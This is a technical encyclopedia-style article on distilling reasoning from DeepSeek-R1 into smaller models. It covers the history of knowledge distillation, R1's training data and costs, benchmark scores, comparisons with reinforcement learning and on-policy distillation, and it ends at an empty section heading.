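# DeepSeek-R1's distilled models and the distillation of reasoning into small language models

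## Teaching small models to reason before 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and six much smaller models that it had trained on text from R1's development. The release drew attention because DeepSeek (2025) described R1 as performing on par with o1, the American company OpenAI's reasoning model, and the company let anyone download R1 and sell products built on it. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee reported in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* that fear of low-cost Chinese AI took $593 billion off the chipmaker Nvidia's market value in a single day a week later.

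DeepSeek made the six small models by distillation, training a "student" model to reproduce the output of a "teacher" model. The appeal is largely lower cost. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the company's paper on the model, reports that R1's underlying network has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the six students have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion, and the smallest can run on modest hardware.

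A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and drawing the next one from that distribution. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts an existing model's parameters to make each next token in a fixed set of finished texts more probable. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead uses the model's own attempts at a question. A checker evaluates the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. For mathematics, Guo and colleagues required the answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming, they ran the code against test cases. Their checker did not grade the intermediate steps. This kind of training has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails, which happens more often with a weak model than with a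 strong one.

The steps between the question and the answer are called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Guo and colleagues print a trace in which an early version of their model tries to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides twice, gets a fourth-degree equation, breaks off with "Wait, wait" and starts again from the original equation. When a student model trains on such a trace, its training data includes the false start and the correction as well as the answer.

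### Matching probabilities and copying text

Distillation is older than reasoning models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the technique its name and worked mainly with classifiers, networks that sort an input into one of several classes. A good image classifier that sees a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. The correct label carries none of this information about which mistakes are near misses, so Hinton and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's whole set of probabilities. They computed these from the network's raw scores $z_i$, one for each class:

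$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature. At its normal value of 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher value flattens them, so that the small ones weigh more in training. With $p_i$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q_i$ for the student's, both at the same temperature, the student minimises the cross-entropy

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

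which is lowest when the two distributions agree. Where they knew the correct label, Hinton and colleagues added the usual loss on that label with a lower weight. They also multiplied the soft loss by $T^2$, because its gradients shrink in proportion to $1/T^2$ as the temperature rises.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. In a further experiment, every 3 was removed from the small network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after a single number, its bias against answering "3", was corrected. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

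A text is a long chain of such classifications, one for each token. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied the idea to machine translation and first did the obvious thing, which was to match the teacher's probabilities at every position. They then asked the student to match the teacher's distribution over complete texts. For an input $s$ and a possible output text $t$, the loss is

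$$L_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_{t} p(t \mid s)\,\log q(t \mid s)$$

No computer can evaluate this sum, since the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Kim and Rush replaced it with a single text $\hat{y}$ that the teacher writes:

$$L_{\text{seq}} \approx -\log q(\hat{y} \mid s) = -\sum_j \log q(\hat{y}_j \mid s, \hat{y}_{<j})$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of supervised fine-tuning on texts the teacher generated. For $\hat{y}$ they used an approximation of the teacher's most probable translation, and noted that one could also sample texts from the teacher. A single translation represents the teacher's distribution poorly, accounting for 1.3% of its probability on average between German and English, but the method still worked. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality.

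An invented example shows how the two forms differ. Suppose a solution so far reads "x² = 9, so x =" and only three tokens can follow. The last two columns show how strongly one training step pushes the student's raw score for each token up or down. At a temperature of 1, this push equals the target probability minus the student's own.

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push when matching probabilities | Push when training on the text "±" |
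|---|---|---|---|---|
| ± | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

Matching probabilities nudges the student towards "3", a half-right answer to which the teacher assigns a fairly high probability. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities would flatten to about 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14, giving "3" still more weight. Training on the written text pushes "3" down almost as hard as "9", because neither appears there. If the teacher writes the continuation many times, this difference averages out, because about 70 texts in a hundred continue with "±", 25 with "3" and 5 with "9". The average push then matches the one in the probability column. Text carries the same information with more noise, so a student needs more of it.

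Distilling from text requires less access to the teacher model. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes white-box methods, which need the teacher's probabilities or internal states, from black-box methods, which need only its output. Companies that sell access to a closed model generally return text, so outsiders can use only black-box methods. DeepSeek also trained its six models on text alone. Researchers call this off-policy distillation because the student learns from text it did not write. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token.

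### Reasoning traces as training data

By 2022 researchers knew that very large models solved more problems when a prompt led them to write out their steps. Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022) noted in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* that such prompts lowered accuracy in models with fewer than about ten billion parameters. The steps that small models wrote were mostly illogical. In December 2022 two groups independently published nearly the same remedy, fine-tuning a small model on steps written by a large one.

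In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) used a 175-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 as the teacher and GPT-3 models with 0.3, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters as students. They prompted the teacher to think step by step, discarded every reasoning trace that ended in a wrong answer, and fine-tuned the students on the rest, which is a simple case of rejection sampling. The filter does not guarantee sound reasoning. On a set of questions about dates, 27.6% of the teacher's correct answers rested on faulty steps.

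The largest student rose from 5% to 33% on MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and to 53% when Ho and colleagues used 64 different traces for each question. The teacher scored 79%. On SVAMP, another arithmetic set, the student scored 13% with one trace per question and 30% with 64. The same model scored 21% after fine-tuning on answers alone. The student improved little on GSM8K, a collection of harder grade-school mathematics problems that take several steps, where it stayed under 7% against the teacher's 40%.

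Magister and colleagues did better on GSM8K with a larger student and a stronger teacher. Their teachers were GPT-3 and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, and their largest student was an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, an open Google model. They included the correct answer in the teacher's prompt, which raised the share of usable traces from 60% to 79%, mostly because the teacher then fixed a missing or mistaken step. After training on PaLM's traces, the student's accuracy rose from 8% to 22%, compared with 57% for PaLM. Using a calculator to correct the student's arithmetic raised its accuracy to 38%, so arithmetic errors accounted for a large part of the remaining gap. Gains were limited on StrategyQA, whose questions also require general knowledge, and the researchers suspected that the smaller model lacked the facts.

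Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, put the traces to a different use. Their student learned two separate tasks, to give the answer and to give the reasoning, and a prefix on the input told it which one to perform. The loss is a weighted sum:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{rationale}}$$

After training, the student gives only the answer, so the reasoning adds no computation. A T5 model with 770 million parameters, trained with PaLM as the teacher, beat PaLM prompted with a few worked examples on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, using only 80% of the available training data. A 220-million-parameter student scored 49.6% on ANLI when it learned the reasoning and the answer as separate tasks, but only 43.5% when Hsieh and colleagues had it write both as one text, which was no better than a student trained without any reasoning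 data.

That result appears to conflict with later work, since the R1 students write their reasoning and answer as one text. But the settings differ greatly. ANLI requires a one-word judgement that a model can often make directly, and traces in this period ran to a few sentences, while R1's run to thousands of tokens. Magister and colleagues, like Hsieh and colleagues, also trained a separate student for each task. A student that beat PaLM on the data set it was trained on had not necessarily matched PaLM's reasoning in general.

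### The warning about imitation

After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, several other groups tried to imitate its general abilities by fine-tuning open models on its replies, and reported that they had nearly caught up. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models improved little or not at all over their untuned versions, however much imitation data the researchers added.

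The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation model 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15% after training on broad conversations.

The same model's score rose to 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%, when Gudibande and colleagues trained it instead on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions of that kind. They concluded that a model acquires most of its ability in pre-training, the initial run over vast amounts of text, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use abilities it already has. On this view, a student can learn a specific skill from a teacher but cannot acquire the teacher's general knowledge. Reasoning distillation is closer to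 teaching a specific skill, because it concentrates on a few kinds of problem and allows wrong answers to be discarded. The experiments did not test long reasoning traces, so they did not show how well reasoning distillation could work. Microsoft researchers tried a version of it in June 2023 with Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on replies from ChatGPT and explanations from GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time.

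### OpenAI's o1 and its hidden traces

The teacher models of 2022 and 2023 were modest reasoners, which limited what their students could learn. OpenAI introduced a much stronger candidate, o1, on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company used RL to train o1 to work at length, catch its own mistakes and change approach when stuck. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition mathematics problems, o1 solved 74% on a single attempt, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. Accuracy rose with more RL and with more time spent on each problem.

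OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from users and showed them a summary generated by a separate step of the system. It wanted to monitor the raw traces for signs of problems such as manipulation, and it believed this required not training them to follow company policy. It did not want to show users the resulting unpoliced text. OpenAI also cited "competitive advantage", which the programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, interpreted as a wish to stop other developers from training on reasoning that OpenAI had paid for.

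By November 2024 a group led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University had partly got around this barrier by fine-tuning a model on tens of thousands of long traces obtained through OpenAI's paid interface. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) reports that the model beat o1-preview, the early public version of o1, on AIME. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) notes that the teacher was o1-mini, a smaller model in the same series that also outscores o1-preview on AIME, so the student had not overtaken its teacher. The group had not seen o1-mini's real traces either. They had prompted it to expand its summaries and treated the result as a reconstruction.

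DeepSeek had meanwhile put online R1-lite-preview, a preview of its own reasoning model, which did display its steps. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, an article on the launch, the free version allowed 50 messages a day, and the company had not yet announced API prices. Under that limit, one user would have needed more than six months to collect ten thousand traces.

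## How DeepSeek made the six models and compared them with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek had no message limit on its own models, so it could generate as many traces as its hardware allowed. By January 2025 it had assembled about 800,000 training samples, which it used in one stage of R1's training and to make the six small models.

R1 began as V3-Base, the pre-trained network behind DeepSeek's general-purpose model V3. DeepSeek first trained V3-Base by RL alone, which raised its score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote traces that were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore returned to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on a few thousand R1-Zero traces, which V3 and human annotators had rewritten in a more natural style. It then ran a first stage of RL with an extra reward for keeping to one language, and used the resulting model to write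 most of the 800,000 samples. Finally, DeepSeek fine-tuned the original V3-Base on all the samples and ran a second stage of RL that also rewarded helpful and harmless replies.

### The 800,000 samples

About 600,000 of the samples came from rejection sampling, in which the model wrote several answers to each question and DeepSeek kept the correct ones. Where a simple rule could not check an answer, V3 compared it with a reference solution. DeepSeek also threw out traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. The other roughly 200,000 samples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and many came from V3's fine-tuning data. For some of these tasks V3 wrote a reasoning trace before the answer, but replies to greetings such as "hello" had no trace.

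Raschka noted in *Understanding Reasoning LLMs* (2025) that the data for the six models came from V3 and from an intermediate checkpoint, a version of R1 saved partway through training. The finished R1 generated none of the reasoning samples, although DeepSeek describes the models as distilled from R1. The checkpoint scored 74.0% on AIME 2024, about six points below the final R1.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives the number and average length of the samples in each domain, from which the last column follows:

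| Domain | Samples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | 100% |

In one of the mathematics samples, positive numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ add up to 17, and the task is to find the $n$ for which the smallest possible value of $\sum_k \sqrt{(2k-1)^2 + a_k^2}$ is a whole number. The trace starts with a geometric picture, switches to calculus and reaches $\sqrt{n^4 + 289}$. It continues with "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps" and goes through the derivation again. It then factors 289, finds $n = 12$ and confirms it by substitution. A short, tidy solution follows the trace.

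The habit of checking arose during R1-Zero's training, whereas DeepSeek chose the chatty tone. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent during that training, though DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and a fixed format. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, but DeepSeek's editors steered the rewritten traces towards "I" because users found that more engaging. Guo and colleagues warn that the vivid reasoning mostly reflects DeepSeek's engineering and may lead users to trust the model more than they should. The distilled models learned the same voice from the samples.

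### Fine-tuning and scores

DeepSeek fine-tuned six open-weight models on the full set. Four were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, and two were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. DeepSeek trained each model for two to three epochs (passes through the data), in batches of 64 samples, with each text limited to 32,768 tokens. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, started at $10^{-4}$ for the smallest model and $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for the largest, and fell to a tenth of its starting value. DeepSeek added no RL stage because it wanted to show what distillation could do alone.

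To score the students, DeepSeek let each one attempt every question $k$ times and took the share of correct attempts, a measure called pass@1:

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ is correct and 0 if not. For AIME, $k$ was 64. The attempts differed because the models sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.6. DeepSeek used sampling because always taking the most probable token had made long traces repetitive.

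The table below adds four tests to AIME 2024. MATH-500 has 500 mathematics problems, most easier than AIME's. GPQA Diamond has doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. LiveCodeBench uses recent programming-contest problems. The last column gives the estimated rating a model would earn on the contest site Codeforces, and all other figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
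|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 53.8 | 1820 |
| Qwen-1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen-7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Llama-8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen-14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Qwen-32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Llama-70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
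| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |

On AIME, the smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o. The three largest students scored within one problem (3.3 points) of one another. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem, the 7B student solved 25 of the 30 problems and R1 solved 26. The 7B student could reach most of the right answers, but far less reliably than R1.

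The later version of the paper includes a result Raschka had wished for, the score of DeepSeek's own large model after fine-tuning alone. V3-Base scored 78.1% on AIME after fine-tuning on the same 800,000 samples. The second stage of RL therefore added less than two points to R1's score on this test, and most of the 32B student's shortfall against R1 is associated with the difference in base model. V3-Base also scored four points higher than the checkpoint that had written the reasoning samples, which was possible because rejection sampling had removed the checkpoint's wrong answers. The 32B student came within 1.5 points of that checkpoint's score.

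The students did less well outside mathematics. The first version of the paper says the 7B student is better than GPT-4o "across the board", but the student scored slightly lower on GPQA. The 1.5B student got about half of GPT-4o's score on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek announced that the 32B and 70B models were "on par" with o1-mini, and they match or beat it on every test here except Codeforces, where they trail by more than 100 rating points.

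GPQA depends heavily on scientific knowledge, which a model acquires mainly in pre-training, and only about 1% of the distillation tokens were science questions. A shortage of data cannot explain the weaker coding scores, since code made up more than a third of the tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that distillation reduced the pre-training computation a Qwen model needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA, but by orders of magnitude on MATH.

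Some of these scores could be inflated if test questions leaked into the training data. DeepSeek took its mathematical fine-tuning questions only from competitions held before 2023, and removed text that shared a run of ten words with a test question. Guo and colleagues concede that this filter misses paraphrases. The filter also did not cover the text that Alibaba and Meta used to pre-train the students.

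### What the students cost

The 804,745 samples, at an average of 5,355 tokens, come to about 4.3 billion tokens. A common rule gives the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes another four. For the 32B student, one pass through the data takes $6 \times (32 \times 10^9) \times (4.3 \times 10^9) \approx 8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, so two to three passes take roughly $2 \times 10^{21}$. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) applies the same rule to V3-Base, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token but was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The result is $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, more than a thousand times as many as for the student.

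Graphics processors (GPUs) never reach their peak speed in training. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that fine-tuning runs at 15% to 35% of the peak speed of the H800, the Nvidia chip DeepSeek used. At those rates, the 32B student took roughly 1,600 to 3,700 GPU hours. The table compares this estimate with DeepSeek's own figures and Epoch AI's figure for the base model, all at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU hour.

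| Step | H800 GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training V3-Base | 2,660,000 | $5.3 million |
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Fine-tuning the 32B student (estimate) | 1,600–3,700 | $3,200–7,400 |

The same arithmetic gives 80 to 180 GPU hours for the 1.5B student, or less than a day on eight of these GPUs. Each training sample cost a little over one cent. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek disclosed R1's training cost only when the journal *Nature* published the paper. The total of 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000, excludes the training of R1's base model, V3-Base. Epoch AI notes that estimates of this kind also omit salaries and trial experiments.

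### The same model trained by reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could match the students' scores through reinforcement learning alone. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base of its best Qwen student, on mathematics, programming and science questions, without using any of the 800,000 samples.

The method was the one behind R1-Zero, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For every question the model writes 16 attempts, and GRPO compares the reward $r_i$ of each attempt with those of the rest of the group:

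$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training then makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails all 16 attempts about 85% of the time. In distillation, by contrast, the student receives a full solution to such a problem whenever the teacher has found one.

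In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, using up to 32,768 tokens per attempt. DeepSeek ran more than 10,000 steps, for a total of over five million attempts. The RL model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model. The gap was 17 points on LiveCodeBench (40.2% against 57.2%) and seven on GPQA (55.0% against 62.1%), but under three on MATH-500, where both models exceeded 91%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the RL model's AIME score to 60.0%, still well below the distilled model's single-attempt score.

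The model trained with RL scored about the same as QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team with the same number of parameters. The distilled model was clearly better than both.

DeepSeek did not publish the computing time for this run, and an estimate depends on how long the attempts were. If they averaged 4,000 tokens, the length that Epoch AI inferred for R1-Zero, the model generated about 20 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the run took $4 \times 10^{21}$ operations, twice as many as distillation. RL also uses chips less efficiently, because generating text one token at a time leaves much of their capacity idle. If the chips ran at 5% to 20% of peak speed, as Epoch AI assumes for RL, the run would have taken 5,500 to 22,000 GPU hours. On these assumptions, RL took several times as many GPU hours as fine-tuning the student, and it produced a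 worse model.

Early in the project, DeepSeek tried RL on a 7B model and on a 16B model that, like V3, uses only part of its network for each token. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves and made no use of the extra length. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more, and Guo and colleagues concluded that how well RL from a base model works depends heavily on the model's capacity.

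A run on Qwen2-Math-7B complicates that conclusion. Alibaba released this model in August 2024, a month before o1, and DeepSeek chose it to ensure that the base model had not seen a reasoning model's traces in pre-training. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. A 7B model could therefore benefit from RL, perhaps because this one had specialised in mathematics. It still scored far below the 7B student, which reached 55.5% on AIME 2024. The student started from the newer Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, so the training method does not explain the whole difference.

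Guo and colleagues concluded that distilling a stronger model into a smaller one works very well, while a small model trained with large-scale RL needs enormous computing power and may still not perform as well as a distilled one. They added that distillation is economical but may not be enough to go "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence", which may still require stronger base models and more RL. The reason, according to Raschka, is that distillation always needs an existing, stronger model to produce the data.

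### Gaps in the comparison

The 25-point difference on AIME is too large to be noise in the test, but it comes from a single RL run. DeepSeek trained the 32B model from the raw base model with nearly the same settings as R1-Zero, not with the fuller recipe it used for R1, which added fine-tuning followed by more RL. For the large model, the fuller recipe hardly changed the AIME score (77.9% to 79.8%) but raised LiveCodeBench from 50.0% to 65.9%. Raschka pointed out that the comparison didn't include a Qwen-32B model trained with the fuller recipe. Such a model might have closed some of the gap, particularly in programming.

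The claim that distillation takes less compute also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. DeepSeek wanted R1 anyway, so each student took only a few thousand additional GPU hours. A developer with no teacher would have needed roughly the 147,000 GPU hours that DeepSeek used, on top of a base model worth millions of dollars, before training the first student. For that developer, RL on the 32B model would have taken much less compute, even at the top of the estimate above. Once DeepSeek had released R1 and its students, few developers needed to train their own teacher.

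The comparison also did not include a model that had gone through distillation and then RL. The two methods can work together, since a distilled student solves more problems and so gives RL more successes to reinforce. DeepSeek had evidently tried this, because the first version of the paper mentions "significant further gains" from RL on the distilled models, though it gives no scores. The later version describes an RL run on the 7B student, but only to test the reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek wrote there that adding RL to distillation "could substantially boost model performance" but left the experiment to other researchers.

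## Later tests of distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek compared one RL run with one distilled model. Other groups have since improved the RL and applied it to distilled models. They have also used on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores the student model's own attempts.

### Better reinforcement learning on the same base

In March 2025 a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong published *DAPO*, a paper on an RL algorithm of the same name. They tested the algorithm on Qwen2.5-32B, which had reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 through DeepSeek's RL and 72.6% through distillation. Their first run, with ordinary GRPO, reached only 30%. A series of changes then raised the score to 50%.

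One change raised GRPO's limit on how much a token's probability can grow in each update from the default factor of 1.2 to 1.28. Under the default, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token already at 0.9 is never held back by the limit. Rare tokens that might begin a different approach therefore stay rare, and the model's attempts at a question become nearly identical. The team also discarded questions on which all 16 attempts succeeded or all failed, because the model learns nothing from them under GRPO, and kept sampling until every question in the batch had a mixed result. Adding this step last raised the score from 42% to 50%.

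The run needed about half as many training steps as DeepSeek's, and each step used the same number of attempts, 512, not counting discarded ones. The result suggests that DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run was not a weak baseline for distillation. Plain GRPO scored much lower when others ran it, and a better algorithm scored only three points higher than DeepSeek's run, still more than 22 points below the distilled model.

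Alibaba got much further with QwQ-32B, which it also built on Qwen2.5-32B and released in the same month. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists its score on AIME 2024 as 79.5%, seven points above the distilled 32B student. On AIME 2025 it scored 69.5%, against the student's 49.6%. Alibaba (2025) credited the result to RL, but the RL did not start from the raw base model. The model card, Qwen's *QwQ-32B*, also lists supervised fine-tuning.

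QwQ-32B comes close to the experiment that Raschka found missing from DeepSeek's paper, a Qwen-32B model trained with the fuller recipe. It shows that such a model can beat one trained by distillation alone, but not that it can do so without a teacher. *Compact Reasoning*, a profile of QwQ-32B, lists the training data as undisclosed, so the fine-tuning texts may have come from a stronger model. Alibaba's announcement also gives no figure for compute.

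### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Luo, Tan and colleagues applied RL to the smallest R1 student, the 1.5B model, and called the result DeepScaleR. They estimated that copying DeepSeek's RL settings would take at least 70,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s even at this size. They reduced this to 3,800 hours, or about $4,500, by starting from a distilled model and capping the length of its attempts, then raising the cap to 16,000 and later 24,000 tokens. They trained on some 40,000 mathematics problems and reported a rise on AIME 2024 from 28.8% to 43.1%, above o1-preview's 40.0%. This still took far more GPU time than distillation, since DeepSeek had probably fine-tuned the 1.5B student in fewer than 200 GPU-hours, though on a faster chip.

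At Nvidia, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) did the same with the 7B and 14B students in *AceReason-Nemotron*, using 128 H100 GPUs. They ran RL on about 49,000 mathematics problems and then on 8,520 programming problems. This still involved R1, because they used its attempts to remove faulty questions and grade the difficulty of the rest. The table compares their models with the R1 students and with OpenMath-Nemotron, a family of models that other researchers had distilled on mathematics alone. All figures are percentages.

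| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 student, 7B | 55.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| The same after RL | 69.0 | 53.6 | 51.8 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron, 7B | 74.8 | 61.2 | – |
| R1 student, 14B | 69.7 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| The same after RL | 78.6 | 67.4 | 61.1 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron, 14B | 76.3 | 63.0 | 19.3 |

In mathematics, more specialised distillation beat RL at 7B, but RL did better at 14B. RL on mathematics alone also raised the 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 37.6% to 44.4%, whereas the distilled 14B OpenMath model was poor at programming. Late in training, the 7B model improved more when trained on only the 2,200 hardest problems than on the full set of 49,000, scoring 65.9% rather than 63.3% on AIME 2024.

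Many similar projects reported gains, but most of those gains did not hold up. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested nine RL-trained versions of the 1.5B student and one of the 7B student under identical conditions. Because each year's AIME has only 30 problems, a model's score on a single run varied by a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points when only the random seed changed. Averaged over ten runs, most of the RL models did not differ significantly from the student they started from. This was unsurprising for two of them, which had aimed at shorter answers. The Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, also showed no reliable gain.

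DeepScaleR was the exception because it kept a lead of about eight points over the 1.5B student on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Its score still fell to 37.0%, six points below the published figure. The Nvidia models came out a month too late for this re-test. Chen and colleagues measured them on 64 attempts per problem. They found that this many attempts reduces the standard error on AIME 2024 to 0.7 points, so gains of 9 to 17 points are too large to be sampling noise.

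Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested three models that other groups had trained by RL from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model of the 7B distilled student. The RL models scored between 23% and 31% on AIME 2024 and between 8% and 11% on AIME 2025, while the distilled student scored 52% and 39%. The RL models were limited to 4,096 tokens per answer, which accounts for some of the difference. Even so, the largest successes of RL on small models at this time all began with a model that had first learned to reason from examples.

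### One score for every token

RL and off-policy distillation have opposite weaknesses. In RL, GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so if a student writes 4,000 tokens of sound reasoning and then makes an error in the last line, training makes all 4,000 less likely. Off-policy distillation provides a training signal for every token, but only in text the teacher wrote. When the student later makes a mistake the teacher would never make, it is in a situation its training did not cover, and errors can accumulate over a long trace.

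On-policy distillation addresses both. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report from an American AI company, describes a simple version:

1. The student writes an attempt at a question, as in RL.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and computes how probable it would have found each token. It writes nothing itself, so this takes a single pass.
3. Each token gets a score, the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
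4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable.

With $p_t$ for the teacher's probabilities at position $t$, $q_t$ for the student's and $y_t$ for the token the student wrote, the score is

$$A_t = \log p_t(y_t) - \log q_t(y_t)$$

Averaged over all the tokens the student might have written, this is the negative of the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution lies from the teacher's:

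$$D_{\text{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t) = \sum_v q_t(v)\,\log\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

Raising the scores therefore brings the two distributions closer together. In the earlier solution that reads "x² = 9, so x =", the teacher gives "±", "3" and "9" probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, while the student gives them 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. The student's score is +0.34 if it writes "±", +0.22 if it writes "3" and −1.79 if it writes "9". The divergence is about 0.32, mainly because the student writes "9" far too often.

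The word "reverse" refers to the weighting. Ordinary distillation weights each token by the teacher's probability, so the student learns to cover everything the teacher might write. The reverse form weights by the student's probability, so a token the student never writes contributes nothing to the loss, however much the teacher favours it. Developers usually run off-policy distillation first because on-policy distillation is good at removing a student's bad habits but poor at teaching it new behaviour.

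Thinking Machines illustrates the scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student model treated it as an arithmetic problem and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not to the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text. The RL reward would have reflected only that the final answer was wrong.

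Because it needs the teacher's probabilities, the method in its standard form suits developers who own the teacher or can download it.

### Three methods from one student

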